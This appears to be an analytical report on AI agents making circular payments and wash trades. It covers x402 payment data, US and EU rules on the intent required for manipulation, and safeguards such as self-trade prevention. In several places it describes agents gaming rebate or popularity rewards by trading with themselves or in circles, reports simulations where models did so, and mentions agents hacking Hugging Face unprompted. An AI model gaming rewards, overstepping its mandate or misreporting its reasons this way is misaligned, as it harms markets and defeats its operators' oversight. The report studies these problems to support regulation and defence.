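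In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine gives three totals for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, a blockchain data company found about $3 million, and Artemis's filter reduced this to $1.6 million. Levine, who works for the investment firm a16z crypto, argues that the small number matters less than the infrastructure large companies are building.

Hodge tried to estimate how much of the money came from agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money remained, and between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents.

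The higher figure includes any wallet whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The lower figure includes only those wallets that also kept this up for months and either appeared in a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. Hodge acknowledges that these tests would miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price. They could also include a script that picks its amounts at random.

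### Scripts or agents?

The largest loops look like campaigns scripted by their operators. Payers received identical starting amounts, 70% of payers in the t54 cluster made their first payment on the same day, and the three self-paying wallets stopped together. A simple program can do all of this, and such scripted payments would belong to the first degree of instruction. Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent, and their data can't show that a language model decided anything.

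The wallets' histories also make it less likely that the circular payments began spontaneously. An agent that started making them while pursuing another goal would probably have made some ordinary purchases first. But lnpay's payers never paid an outside seller, and the three self-paying wallets made almost all their payments to themselves. This is not conclusive, since an agent could have opened new wallets for the circular payments.

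Still, x402 has the conditions for circular payments at the third degree. Suppose an operator tells an agent to make a new data service as popular as possible. If the agent controls several wallets and knows that an index ranks services by payments received, it could choose to buy from its own service thousands of times for very little money, even though the operator asked only for popularity.

Coinbase now lets settlements include optional labels that identify the app that offered the service, the facilitator that handled the payment and the client that made it. Investigators could use these labels to find wallets that bought from outside sellers for weeks and then switched to their own operator's service when a reward became available. However, Coinbase says the labels also enable "rewards tracking", and a reward based on the number of payments would give agents another reason to pay themselves.

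## What the law requires by way of intent

Trading records can show that wallets traded in a circle, but US rules against wash trading generally also require proof that somebody had guilty knowledge or intent, which lawyers call scienter. EU rules depend more on whether the trades were likely to mislead the market, so they are easier to apply to an agent that nobody told to wash trade.

To compare the rules, suppose an operator puts $5,000 in a wallet, tells an agent to "grow this account" and lets it open more wallets. The agent finds an exchange that pays a rebate on trading volume and starts selling a token back and forth between its own wallets. In this case, which is the third degree of instruction, the operator never mentioned volume and doesn't check the trades.

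| Rule | Markets | State of mind | Does it reach spot tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash-sale ban, US Commodity Exchange Act | Futures, options and swaps | None in the text, but courts require intent | No |
| Section 9(a), US Securities Exchange Act | Securities | Purpose of creating a misleading appearance | Only if they are securities |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Commodities, futures and swaps | Intent or recklessness | Yes, if they are commodities |
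| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Commodities, futures and swaps | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Yes, if they are commodities |
| Article 12, EU Market Abuse Regulation | Financial instruments | None in the text for misleading trades | Only if they are financial instruments |
| Article 91, EU Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation | Other crypto-assets on trading platforms | None in the text for misleading trades | Yes |
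| EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse | Financial instruments | Intent | Only if they are financial instruments |

A spot token is one that the seller delivers immediately, as in the example, rather than through a futures contract.

### The ban on wash sales of futures

The *Prohibited transactions* section of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures, forbids any person to enter into a futures contract, option or swap that amounts to a wash sale or that traders commonly call one. The ban applies if people could use the transaction to hedge, set prices or deliver the commodity. "Wash sale" here means a wash trade and is unrelated to the tax rule of the same name.

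The wash-sale ban doesn't mention a state of mind, although the same section defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before execution. This difference is at most weak evidence that Congress left intent out of the wash-sale ban on purpose, because Congress added the spoofing clause in 2010, more than 70 years after the original ban.

Courts have required intent for wash trading. In Reddy v. CFTC (1999), a federal appeals court described wash trading as a simultaneous purchase and sale "designed to negate each other". In Wilson v. CFTC (2003), another appeals court looked for a purchase and sale of the same futures contract at the same or a similar price, and an intent to avoid a genuine trade. Traders rarely admit to that intent, so the CFTC and the courts usually infer it from the trades. If someone enters matching orders moments apart, ends up with no position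 and can't give another reason for the trades, intent is the most likely explanation.

This inference is reasonable when a person enters both orders, but in the example the operator entered neither. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of what the operator wanted, though it may be good evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

The ban doesn't cover the example, because the agent is trading a spot token. It would cover trades in bitcoin futures. It might also cover trades on Polymarket, because the CFTC classified the exchange's contracts as swaps in a 2022 order.

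### Securities and the purpose of a trade

Section 9(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers stocks and other securities, prohibits certain trades made "for the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance of active trading". One example is a sale that leaves beneficial ownership unchanged, such as a sale between two wallets with the same owner. Another is an order placed by someone who knows that a matching order of about the same size and price will arrive at about the same time. That could include orders from colluding agents with different operators.

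The required purpose would be hard to prove in the example. The operator wanted a profit. Even if a court considered the agent's purpose instead, that purpose was to earn a rebate, and misleading other traders was arguably a side effect. A prosecutor could reply that the exchange meant to pay only for genuine volume, so the agent had to create a false appearance of trading to earn the rebate. This argument would be stronger if the exchange's rules excluded self-trades and the agent had read them.

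Investors can also sue a person who "willfully participates" in such a violation, but only if it affected the price at which they bought or sold. Circular trades at the market price may not have affected that price.

Section 10(b) of the same act bans manipulative and deceptive devices more broadly. The Supreme Court has read it to require intentional misconduct, although lower courts also accept some forms of recklessness. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove intent to deceive, under this section or the wire fraud statute, when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself.

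These securities rules don't reach most crypto tokens. In a conversation that the Milken Institute (2026) published in May, the former regulator Michael Piwowar said that in the US the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is responsible for tokens that are securities and the CFTC for all others.

### When recklessness is enough

CFTC Rule 180.1 is the US rule most likely to apply to the example. It prohibits fraud and manipulative devices in connection with futures, swaps or the sale of any commodity in interstate commerce, whether a person acts intentionally or recklessly. The CFTC treats bitcoin as a commodity, and federal district courts have accepted that its authority extends to virtual currencies. According to Mondaq's *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule*, the agency has used Rule 180.1 against wash trading and against fraud in digital asset sales.

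The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), published when the agency adopted the rule, defines recklessness as conduct so careless that one can hardly believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. The CFTC doesn't have to prove actual knowledge, an artificial price or harm to other traders, but negligence and good-faith mistakes do not violate the rule.

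Several industry groups wanted the CFTC to require specific intent, or at least "extreme recklessness". Senator Carl Levin asked for a rule requiring traders to show that their conduct was not manipulative. The CFTC rejected a specific-intent requirement but kept the burden of proof on the accuser, who must show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

Under this definition, the operator's liability would depend heavily on what they knew:

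| What the operator knew | Probable result under Rule 180.1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the rebate or the extra wallets | No violation |
| The exchange paid for volume, and the agent had several wallets | Perhaps negligent, but probably not reckless |
| The agent had traded in circles before, and the operator restarted it without changes | Probably reckless |
| The agent was trading in circles, and the operator let it continue to collect the rebate | Reckless or intentional |

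These predictions are based on the CFTC's definition, not on decided cases. In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), lawyers at Husch Blackwell say it is unclear who, if anyone, has the required state of mind when an autonomous agent makes the decisions. In a 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing law applies to their use of AI, but did not address this problem.

Rule 180.2, which prohibits price manipulation, is much harder to violate by accident. The CFTC must prove that someone had the ability to influence the price, specifically intended to create an artificial price, and caused one. An operator trading for profit and an agent trading to earn a rebate would probably both lack that intent. But using someone else to execute the trades is no defence, so an operator who did intend to manipulate the price could not blame the agent.

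In the Coinbase settlement, the CFTC applied Rule 180.1 to both deliberate and accidental self-trades. It classed an employee's deliberate self-trades as a manipulative device. It held Coinbase responsible for them as his employer, although he had used accounts tied to his personal email addresses.

For the trades between the Hedger and the Replicator, the CFTC relied on a different part of the rule, which prohibits false or misleading market reports. Coinbase had told customers that it traded on its own exchange, but not that it used more than one program and account. The violation was recklessly publishing the resulting volume.

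This part of the rule also covers anyone who causes a false report, so it could apply to an ordinary operator, who doesn't publish trading volume. An agent that trades in circles causes the exchange to publish inflated volume. The CFTC could make this argument against the operator, though it would still have to prove knowledge or recklessness. The rule exempts people who send false information to a price-reporting service by mistake and in good faith.

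### Misleading signals under EU law

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) defines manipulation mainly by its effects. It covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about a financial instrument's supply, demand or price. Traders have a defence if they establish that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators accept.

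Most crypto tokens are not financial instruments, so they fall under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) instead. Article 91 of MiCA defines misleading trades in almost the same way and makes an exception for trades made for legitimate reasons. It applies to tokens that a trading platform has listed or that someone has asked it to list, even if the trade takes place elsewhere. A token that trades only in automated pools may therefore fall outside it. MiCA also excludes tokens that are truly unique, so it would not cover most of the NFT wash trading at LooksRare.

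Neither article mentions purpose or knowledge in its clause on misleading trades. The EU's lawmakers seem to have left them out deliberately, since both articles' clauses on spreading false information apply only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false.

The agent's trades would probably meet the definition in article 91 if they made up a noticeable share of the token's volume. Other traders could mistake them for real demand, and a rebate is hardly a legitimate reason to trade with oneself. A few accidental self-trades in a busy market probably would not meet it, because they are unlikely to mislead anyone and may come from strategies that are legitimate on their own.

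Even without an intent requirement, a national authority would still have to identify the person who engaged in the manipulation. The operator is the obvious candidate because the agent is not a legal person and trades with the operator's money, but article 91 does not specifically address software that chooses its own trades. MiCA also requires authorities to consider whether someone broke the rules intentionally or negligently when setting the penalty.

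Criminal law is stricter about intent. A separate EU directive from 2014 requires member states to treat market manipulation as a crime at least when the case is serious and the person acted intentionally. They can go further, but the directive doesn't oblige them to prosecute an operator who was only careless.

### Accidental self-trades at a brokerage

US securities regulation already addresses programs that trade with each other by accident. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US securities brokers, and its Rule 5210 forbids them to report a trade unless they believe it is genuine. In 2014, FINRA added guidance on self-trades, which it defines as unintentional trades between orders from the same firm that leave beneficial ownership unchanged.

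FINRA generally accepts self-trades as genuine if they come from unrelated algorithms or separate trading strategies. If they come from the same or related algorithms or trading desks, the firm must have procedures to look for and prevent a pattern of self-trades. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit in the firm's system of internal controls.

This means nobody has to look for intent each time two orders match. A firm without suitable procedures can break the rule even if nobody wanted the trades, but an occasional accident isn't a violation if those procedures are in place.

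Such a rule would give the example agent little protection, because its orders all come from one program trading between its own wallets and are clearly related. Ten agents that do different jobs for one operator are a harder case. If the same person manages them all, FINRA would presumably treat them as related, even if they never exchange information. The operator would have a better argument that the agents are unrelated if separate teams ran them under separate controls.

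Rule 5210 does not apply to the operator in the example, who is not a broker and isn't trading a security, so it is more useful as a model for new rules than as a way to regulate existing crypto agents.

### When people plan the trades

Prosecutors can prove intent much more easily if people ordered the wash trades. In October 2024, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Gotbit, a company that traded crypto tokens for their issuers, and several of its staff. Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, had explained in a 2019 interview how he wrote a program to inflate a token's trading volume so that the token could be listed on CoinMarketCap and larger exchanges. According to prosecutors, employees kept spreadsheets comparing the volume they had created with the market's natural volume.

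Andriunin and Gotbit pleaded guilty in 2025 to wire fraud and to conspiring to commit market manipulation and wire fraud. Andriunin received an eight-month prison sentence, and Gotbit agreed to forfeit about $23 million in crypto. The trades were automated, but this posed no problem for prosecutors because the program did what its owners had designed it to do, which is the first degree of instruction. The case also shows that prosecutors can charge wash trading in spot tokens as wire fraud, which doesn't depend on whether a token is a security or a commodity.

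However, wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. If the interview, the spreadsheets and the promises to clients were replaced with the instruction "grow this account", very little evidence of that intent would remain. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) doubt whether the confidence federal authorities have expressed in existing law is justified for agentic AI, especially in criminal cases.

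A volume target falls somewhere between Gotbit and the example. An operator who demands $1 million of trades by Friday in a market with almost no other traders may not have mentioned wash trades, but would struggle to explain how else they expected the target to be met.

### Whose state of mind counts

The operator chose the goal, supplied the money and keeps the profit. Robinhood's terms treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and, as LexBlog reports, require the customer to assume "all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Those terms may determine whether Robinhood or the customer bears a loss, but they don't bind a regulator, and a customer can accept responsibility for a trade without having intended it.

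The model's developer probably knows more about how the model tends to behave, but it usually won't know which exchange an operator will use or how many wallets the agent will have. The case against a developer would be stronger if it sold an agent specifically for earning airdrops and had found in tests that the agent traded in circles. Platforms that connect agents to markets could also face claims. According to LexBlog, the developer, the platform and the user will likely dispute responsibility, much as people have spent years litigating whether the developers of crypto protocols are liable for what others do with them.

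It is also possible that nobody had the required state of mind. The legal scholar Gregory Scopino raised this problem in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015), before language models could trade. Rules that require scienter are hard to enforce if a trading system does something its programmers neither intended nor expected.

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, has made a similar argument about current agents. In the firm's article series *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he argues that liability depends on being able to trace conduct to people and judge what they intended and controlled, and that the law on manipulation has always assumed an actor who wants to mislead the market. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction, Hall wrote *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities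 Markets*, which considers how regulators might respond to a similar incident in the securities markets and whether there is a substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

There are at least five candidates. Some would use existing law, and others would need new rules.

### Treating the agent like an employee

A court could hold the operator liable for the agent's acts, as the CFTC held Coinbase liable for its employee's. The Commodity Exchange Act attributes to a person or company the acts of any "official, agent, or other person" acting for them within the scope of employment or office. The phrase "other person" suggests that Congress was thinking of people and organisations, so the word "agent" may not cover an AI agent.

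The Coinbase employee intended to wash trade, and that intent could be attributed to the company. AI agents pose a more serious problem, because a court would first have to decide that a program can intend something or be reckless. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose avoiding this question by judging a program's behaviour by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would do, and holding the people and companies that use it responsible.

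One objection is that an employer has much more control over an employee than a typical customer has over a language model. An employer can question employees, train them and dismiss them, and employees have their own reasons to fear prosecution. But the operator receives the rebate, and nobody else is in a better position to stop the agent once it is running.

A related theory concerns companies in which no single person knows enough to have the required intent. One employee might know that an exchange pays for volume, another might have given the agent several wallets, and a third might receive reports of unusually high turnover. Some US courts have let a company's liability rest on the combined knowledge of its staff, while others require one person to have the guilty state of mind. Industry groups asked the CFTC to rule out combined knowledge under Rule 180.1. The agency refused, partly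 because the theory encourages companies to maintain good communication and controls.

Combined knowledge could help a case against a trading firm, but not against one person with one agent. It also doesn't establish that a company knows the information in its model's input. A court might accept that the company knows this information more readily than that the model has intentions, since companies are already responsible for information in their ordinary records.

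### Recklessness in deploying the agent

Another approach is to ignore the agent's state of mind and ask whether the operator was reckless to deploy it. Rule 180.1 already allows this. The relevant facts would include the agent's goal, its access to several wallets, the reward for trading volume and any earlier incidents.

Pleading ignorance will become harder as evidence accumulates. In the experiment by Sugiura and colleagues, two copies of GPT-6 Astra running rival coffee companies traded in circles to reach a profit target. ALM (2025), a legal publisher, quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warning that agents told to maximise profits may converge on "coordinated market manipulation". A professional trading firm can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable, although a retail customer still might.

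The main objection is that the CFTC defines recklessness as something close to actual awareness, so an operator who never looks at the trades may be safer than one who checks them, notices something odd and does nothing. In 2011 the Petroleum Marketers Association of America, a trade group, proposed that the recklessness standard impose stronger duties of diligence on anyone who uses automated trading systems. Failing to look would then itself count against the operator.

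### Failure to supervise

The same association asked the CFTC to require internal controls for trading algorithms, such as logs and notices of important changes to their code. The CFTC declined because the request went beyond the rule it was writing, but said it could consider a supervisory failure, among other facts, when deciding whether someone had violated the rule.

Another CFTC rule, 166.3, requires registered firms to supervise their staff and agents diligently. The CFTC doesn't have to prove that the firm wanted the misconduct. A brokerage that let an autonomous agent make circular trades for months could face a penalty even if nobody at the firm intended or noticed them.

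This approach fits unprompted wash trading well because it penalises the failure to prevent such trades, but it reaches only regulated firms. The operator in the example is not registered with the CFTC, and neither was Coinbase at the time of its settlement.

According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, the law professor Tom Lin proposes that the SEC and the Department of Justice strengthen financial firms' incentives by seeking heavier penalties for AI-related misconduct and showing leniency to firms that tried to prevent it. He compares this to federal sentencing guidelines, which use a score to adjust penalties for companies. Critics of regulation through individual cases object that similar violations may lead to very different penalties. Lin acknowledges the concern and says regulators should also publish clear guidance.

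### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the operator would be responsible for any circular trade between wallets under their control, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. An authority would need only the trading records and proof of who controlled the wallets, though proof of control can be hard to obtain.

But strict liability would also punish accidents that do little harm. A firm with several unrelated strategies would be liable for self-trades that FINRA now accepts as genuine, and might offer fewer prices to other traders as a result. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee opposes strict liability for AI partly because it could discourage innovation and keep small firms out of the market. He prefers a sliding scale, in which intent requirements are easier to meet when an AI system is opaque or has little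 human supervision. Under that scale, the operator in the example would be easier to hold liable than someone who approves every trade.

A milder version of strict liability would make the operator return the rebate without paying a penalty. This seems fair even if the trades were accidental, since the operator did nothing to earn the money. It would also remove most of the profit from volume rewards, though it would do less to deter wash trades meant to attract buyers.

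### Reading intent from the agent's log

Unlike older trading programs, a language-model agent may leave a written record of its reasoning. A log entry such as "sell to wallet B and buy back to reach the next rebate level" would be far more direct evidence of a plan than investigators usually get from trades.

The agent's log would still be uncertain evidence, because a model's explanation can misstate why it acted. A log that shows no intent to wash trade therefore doesn't prove that the trades were innocent. Even a reliable log would show what the agent was trying to do, and a court would still need a reason to attribute that intent to the operator.

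The log may be more useful as evidence of what the operator knew. If the software sent the operator a daily summary that mentioned the circular trades, it would be hard to believe the operator was unaware of them, but a mention somewhere in thousands of pages that nobody opened would prove much less. Relying on logs could also discourage operators from keeping them, unless the law required it.

### The CFTC forum and the state of US legislation

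US regulators have begun to discuss these questions. At a CFTC forum on October 28, 2026, the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes ether (locks it up to help run the blockchain) and buys groceries with the rewards. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* reports that he asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for the agent's actions, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades.

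Selig also said that agents built on similar models might trade in correlated ways and that their speed could make markets harder to monitor. He expected benefits too, such as better risk management for small traders. According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, he promised an approach that accounts for the risks and asked the industry for suggestions.

In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill that would give the CFTC direct authority over spot markets in many digital assets. But Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reported in October 2026 that Congress had been unable to pass crypto legislation before the midterm elections, and that Selig was pressing ahead with his own rules.

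Hall also wants Congress to legislate promptly on agents, rather than repeat the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto", as Davis Polk quotes him. A law that only moved spot tokens from one regulator to another would not settle whether an operator is liable for wash trades that nobody requested. To settle that, Congress would also have to say what an operator must do to prevent them, or whose knowledge counts when an agent makes them.

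## Safeguards at the exchange, the wallet and the firm

An agent's order passes through its operator's software, then the wallet that holds the money, then the exchange. Each can block some circular trades. The table compares six safeguards against the five routes described earlier: an agent that trades against its own orders, several agents run by one operator, copies of one model run by different operators, an agent that treats volume as success, and agents that reach an agreement.

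| Safeguard | Own orders | One operator | Copies of one model | Volume as success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that ignores volume rewards | Open | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| One record of all wallets and orders | Closed | Closed | Open | Mostly closed | Open |
| Turnover limit at the wallet | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Self-trade prevention with owner codes | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open | Mostly closed | Open |
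| Fees higher than the reward | Open | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| Rewards for holdings or outside trades | Open | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Partly closed |

Copies of one model are the least restricted, but most trades between them would not be wash trades anyway.

### The operator's goals and records

The easiest safeguard is for an operator to judge an agent by its profit after fees, excluding rebates, points and expected airdrops, so that a round trip never looks profitable in itself. But honest market makers often depend on rebates, so an agent that ignores them may turn down worthwhile trades. Changing the agent's goal also can't prevent accidental self-trades, such as those Claude Sonnet 5.5 made in the simulation by Nandi and colleagues.

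To prevent accidental self-trades, the operator needs one record of all its wallets and open orders. Before an order goes out, a program compares it with the open orders from every other wallet and rejects it if it would match any of them. A similar check stopped the self-trades in that simulation, though it had to cover only one account.

A pool has no open orders to compare, so the program should also add up purchases and sales across the wallets. If the wallets traded $50,000 of a token in a day and together hold the same amount as before, the program should alert someone to review the trades. It shouldn't block them automatically, because honest market making would trigger the same alert.

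The agents don't need access to this record. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014), a brokerage can argue that two algorithms are unrelated if information barriers separate them or different people supervise them. That argument would be harder to make if the agents could read each other's orders. An agent that knew about the other wallets could also plan trades with them.

Logs help mainly after the fact. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need, including the agent's inputs and memory, the model version, the authorization for each order, and outside records from a broker or blockchain. None of the studies they reviewed kept everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The studies most often recorded the agent's own reasoning, which Ren and colleagues consider weak evidence.

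When several agents are involved, it may also be hard to find out how a ring started. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### Duties that trading firms already have

EU law already requires many of these safeguards from investment firms that use trading algorithms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately and identify which algorithm sent each one. It must run automated surveillance for market manipulation on all trading through its systems, including its clients', and check its logs against the records of exchanges and brokers.

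The regulation also requires a trading system to switch off after a strategy has been executed a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This would interrupt an agent that kept passing the same tokens between two wallets, if the firm's software counted those trades as repeats of one strategy.

*Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the same regulation, requires firms to test that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". An algorithm that wash traded without anyone asking it to would fail this standard, whoever was at fault. But a test covers only the version tested, and Ren and colleagues point out that vendors can update a language model while a firm is using it.

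ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, recommends in a non-binding briefing that firms consider testing again after changes such as retraining a model. It also holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from others, so a trading firm could not shift its duties to the model's developer. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must ensure that they follow the rules too. This could affect brokers that let customers connect their own agents, if the connection counts as direct access.

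In the United States, FINRA's rule on self-trades between related algorithms sets no numerical threshold for what counts as a pattern, which can depend on the volume of the trades, their regularity or both. FINRA wanted the rule because it had found that trades with no change of owner sometimes made up more than 5% of a security's volume on a given day, according to a document the SEC published in 2013. US guidance on how banks should manage their models is less helpful because the version issued in April 2026 leaves out agentic AI, according to Ren and colleagues.

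Surveillance could in principle uncover circular trades that arise by any of the five routes. But these duties apply to regulated firms and mostly to securities and other financial instruments, so they don't cover someone who runs a few agents on a crypto exchange from home. There seem to be no published figures on how much these duties have reduced self-trades.

### Limits and checks at the wallet

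Wallet software can enforce limits that the agent cannot change, such as a maximum payment, a daily budget or a list of approved recipients. Mao and colleagues call an agent "delegated" if it trades independently within such limits and people periodically review its activity.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined the code of seven academic trading systems and found that none enforced a position limit or a maximum loss outside the language model. None of the seven could place real orders, so the finding is weak evidence about commercial agents. In the paper's simulated market, automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes that a fake headline otherwise caused. Nobody appears to have tested such limits against wash trading.

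A loss limit would probably do little to stop wash trading, because each trade loses so little money. Suppose the wallet software stops an agent once it has lost $50 in a day. A $1,000 round trip through a pool with a 0.3% fee costs about $6, so the agent could make eight a day and add $16,000 to the market's volume. On an exchange without fees, it might never reach the limit. A position limit doesn't help much either, since a round trip leaves the agent's position unchanged.

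A limit on turnover is more effective. An agent limited to $5,000 of trades a day can't add more than that to the day's volume, whatever its reasons for trading. But the same limit would stop an honest market maker, which has to trade often to profit from small price differences.

Checks on individual requests have a different weakness, since each side of a wash trade can look ordinary on its own. If agent A asks to sell 100 tokens and agent B asks to buy 100, a checker needs information about both agents and their shared owner to recognise the wash trade. The language model that checked requests on Li and colleagues' simulated exchange had this problem.

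When a firm splits a large order into small ones, ESMA expects the firm to apply size limits to the whole order as well as to each piece, because every piece can be within the limit when the total is not. A wallet provider could likewise add up the trades of all wallets with the same owner, although it would miss any wallets held with other providers.

### Self-trade prevention

An exchange with an order book can use self-trade prevention, which means refusing to match two orders from the same owner. CME Group's *CME Globex Self-Match Prevention* describes one version. A firm registers for a random seven-digit code and attaches it to its orders. Several accounts can share a code if they have a common owner. If a buy order and a sell order with the same code are about to match, the exchange cancels one of them.

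Suppose wallets A and B share an owner code. Wallet A offers 100 tokens at $10, and a stranger behind it in the queue offers 80 at the same price. Wallet B then bids $10 for 100 tokens.

| Exchange's rule | Result | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| No prevention | B buys 100 tokens from A | $1,000 |
| Cancel newest | B's order disappears and A's offer stays | $0 |
| Cancel oldest | A's offer disappears, B buys 80 tokens from the stranger and keeps bidding for 20 | $800 |
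| Cancel both | Both orders disappear | $0 |

The $800 in the third case is genuine volume. CME Group lets futures traders choose whether to cancel the newest or the oldest order, and cancels the oldest if they don't choose. Hypercall's *Self-Trade Prevention (STP)* describes a crypto exchange that always cancels both.

Self-trade prevention can help honest market makers, but it can also disrupt their work. According to TSX's *Order Types and Functionality Guide*, Canadian rules allow one person to place orders to buy and sell a stock at the same price, as long as that person trades only with others. Self-trade prevention makes it easier to do this without breaking the rules by accident. But if a self-match at CME Group involves quotes that a market maker sent in bulk, the exchange cancels all of that market maker's resting quotes in that product group from the same session.

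Self-match prevention has gaps even when the owner uses a code. Some futures traders place spread orders, for example to buy the March contract and sell the June one. CME Group's system can use part of such an order to create an "implied" offer in a single month. CME Group says self-match prevention does not stop an owner's other orders from matching that implied offer.

### Wallets without a common owner code

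The exchange must first know that two orders have the same owner, and exchanges compare different things to determine this. Coinbase's *Exchange Matching Engine* says that two orders from the same user do not fill each other. Binance compares accounts and also a group code that several accounts can share, but lets traders exempt an order from the check.

Crypto exchanges that identify traders only by their wallets have less information for detecting self-trades. Hypercall compares wallet addresses rather than the keys that agents use to sign orders, so it should catch two agents that trade with each other from one wallet. Hyperliquid's *Self-trade prevention* also covers trades within one address. N1's *Self-Trade Prevention* is narrower because it does not cover matches between subaccounts, even if one wallet owns both.

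If wallets A and B in the example have no common code, the exchange treats them as unrelated and matches their orders. This gap can be large. Polymarket blocks trades within a single wallet, so most of the suspected wash trading that Sirolly and colleagues found there must have been between different wallets. Even if every wallet had a code, agents with different owners could still trade in a circle. Self-trade prevention also can't help in a pool, which has no orders to match.

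Voluntary codes mainly prevent accidental wash trading, because an owner who wants to wash trade has no reason to use them. If the codes were compulsory, the exchange would have to check who owns each wallet, and traders would lose some privacy. An independent service could limit that loss by checking identities and giving the exchange only a random code for each owner. The exchange could still link all of a trader's wallets, though, and the service would hold sensitive information that might leak.

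An exchange could avoid identity checks by guessing who owns a wallet from its source of funds, but this could block honest trades. Ling and colleagues consider it ordinary for a company to fund wallets for its customers. If an exchange treated all those wallets as having one owner, customers who had never met would be unable to trade with each other.

A platform could instead investigate only the most suspicious wallets. *The Dark Side of NFTs* recalculated its wash trading figures without the 10,594 transactions linked to suspicious pairs and groups of wallets. These wallets were only 0.082% of the total, but leaving out their transactions reduced the value of three kinds of suspected wash trading by 29%, 33% and 73%. The calculation used past data, and some of those traders might have returned with new wallets if a marketplace had excluded them.

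### Fees

Fees deter deliberate wash trades if they exceed what the trades bring in. They do less to prevent accidental ones, because an agent that doesn't detect that it is trading with itself can't take the wasted fee into account. They also do little to discourage someone who owns most of a liquidity pool and so gets most of the fees back.

People will pay substantial fees to wash trade if they expect enough in return. IDEX and EtherDelta, the exchanges that Victor and Weintraud studied, both charged 0.3%. Wash traders there paid about $478,000 in fees, and at the end of 2017 they made most of the trades on IDEX. A 0.3% fee therefore does not always prevent wash trading, but these figures don't show how much there would have been without the fee.

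A before-and-after comparison would be better evidence, but the nearest example, Coinbase's January 2026 fee for x402 payments, coincided with the shutdown of large groups of wallets, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Honest traders also have to pay higher fees. If an exchange with $10 million of honest volume a day raised its fee from 0.1% to 0.3%, those traders would pay an extra $20,000 a day or trade less. Cutting a volume reward by 0.2 percentage points would reduce the profit from wash trades as much as the fee increase would, and would save the exchange money.

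### Paying for something other than volume

A platform that wants to keep a reward can change which trading earns it. Suppose three wallets with one owner pass $1,000 of tokens in a circle, a market maker buys $5,000 of tokens from strangers and sells $5,000 to others, and an investor buys $1,000 of tokens and keeps them. The table shows how much would count towards a reward under three rules.

| Trader | All volume | Net change in holdings | Volume with outsiders |
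|---|---|---|---|
| Three-wallet ring | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Market maker | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Investor | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The ring's total is $6,000 because each of its three trades counts once for the buyer and once for the seller.

If a platform rewards net changes in each wallet's holdings, a wash trading ring earns no reward as long as the tokens return to their original wallets before the platform measures them. The platform doesn't need to know who owns the wallets. But if the tokens haven't returned by then, a sale between two wallets with the same owner can look like a new investment. Rewarding the amount a wallet holds over several months avoids this, since moving tokens between wallets doesn't increase the owner's total. Under both rules, however, market makers earn little or nothing, even though their trades make it easier for everyone else to trade.

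Paying for trades with outsiders is fair to the market maker, but the platform then has to decide who counts as an outsider. If it considers only ownership, three colluding agents with different owners would still count as outsiders to one another. The platform could also require each trader to deal with a wide range of counterparties, but that might exclude honest traders in a thin market.

There is little evidence on how well either rule works in practice. The reward cut at LooksRare is not evidence either way, because the marketplace still paid for volume afterwards. The rating method that Ramji and colleagues proposed for x402 sellers also counts only money spent with outsiders. By their calculation, it makes manipulation far more expensive, but an exchange would still need to test a similar rule on traders.
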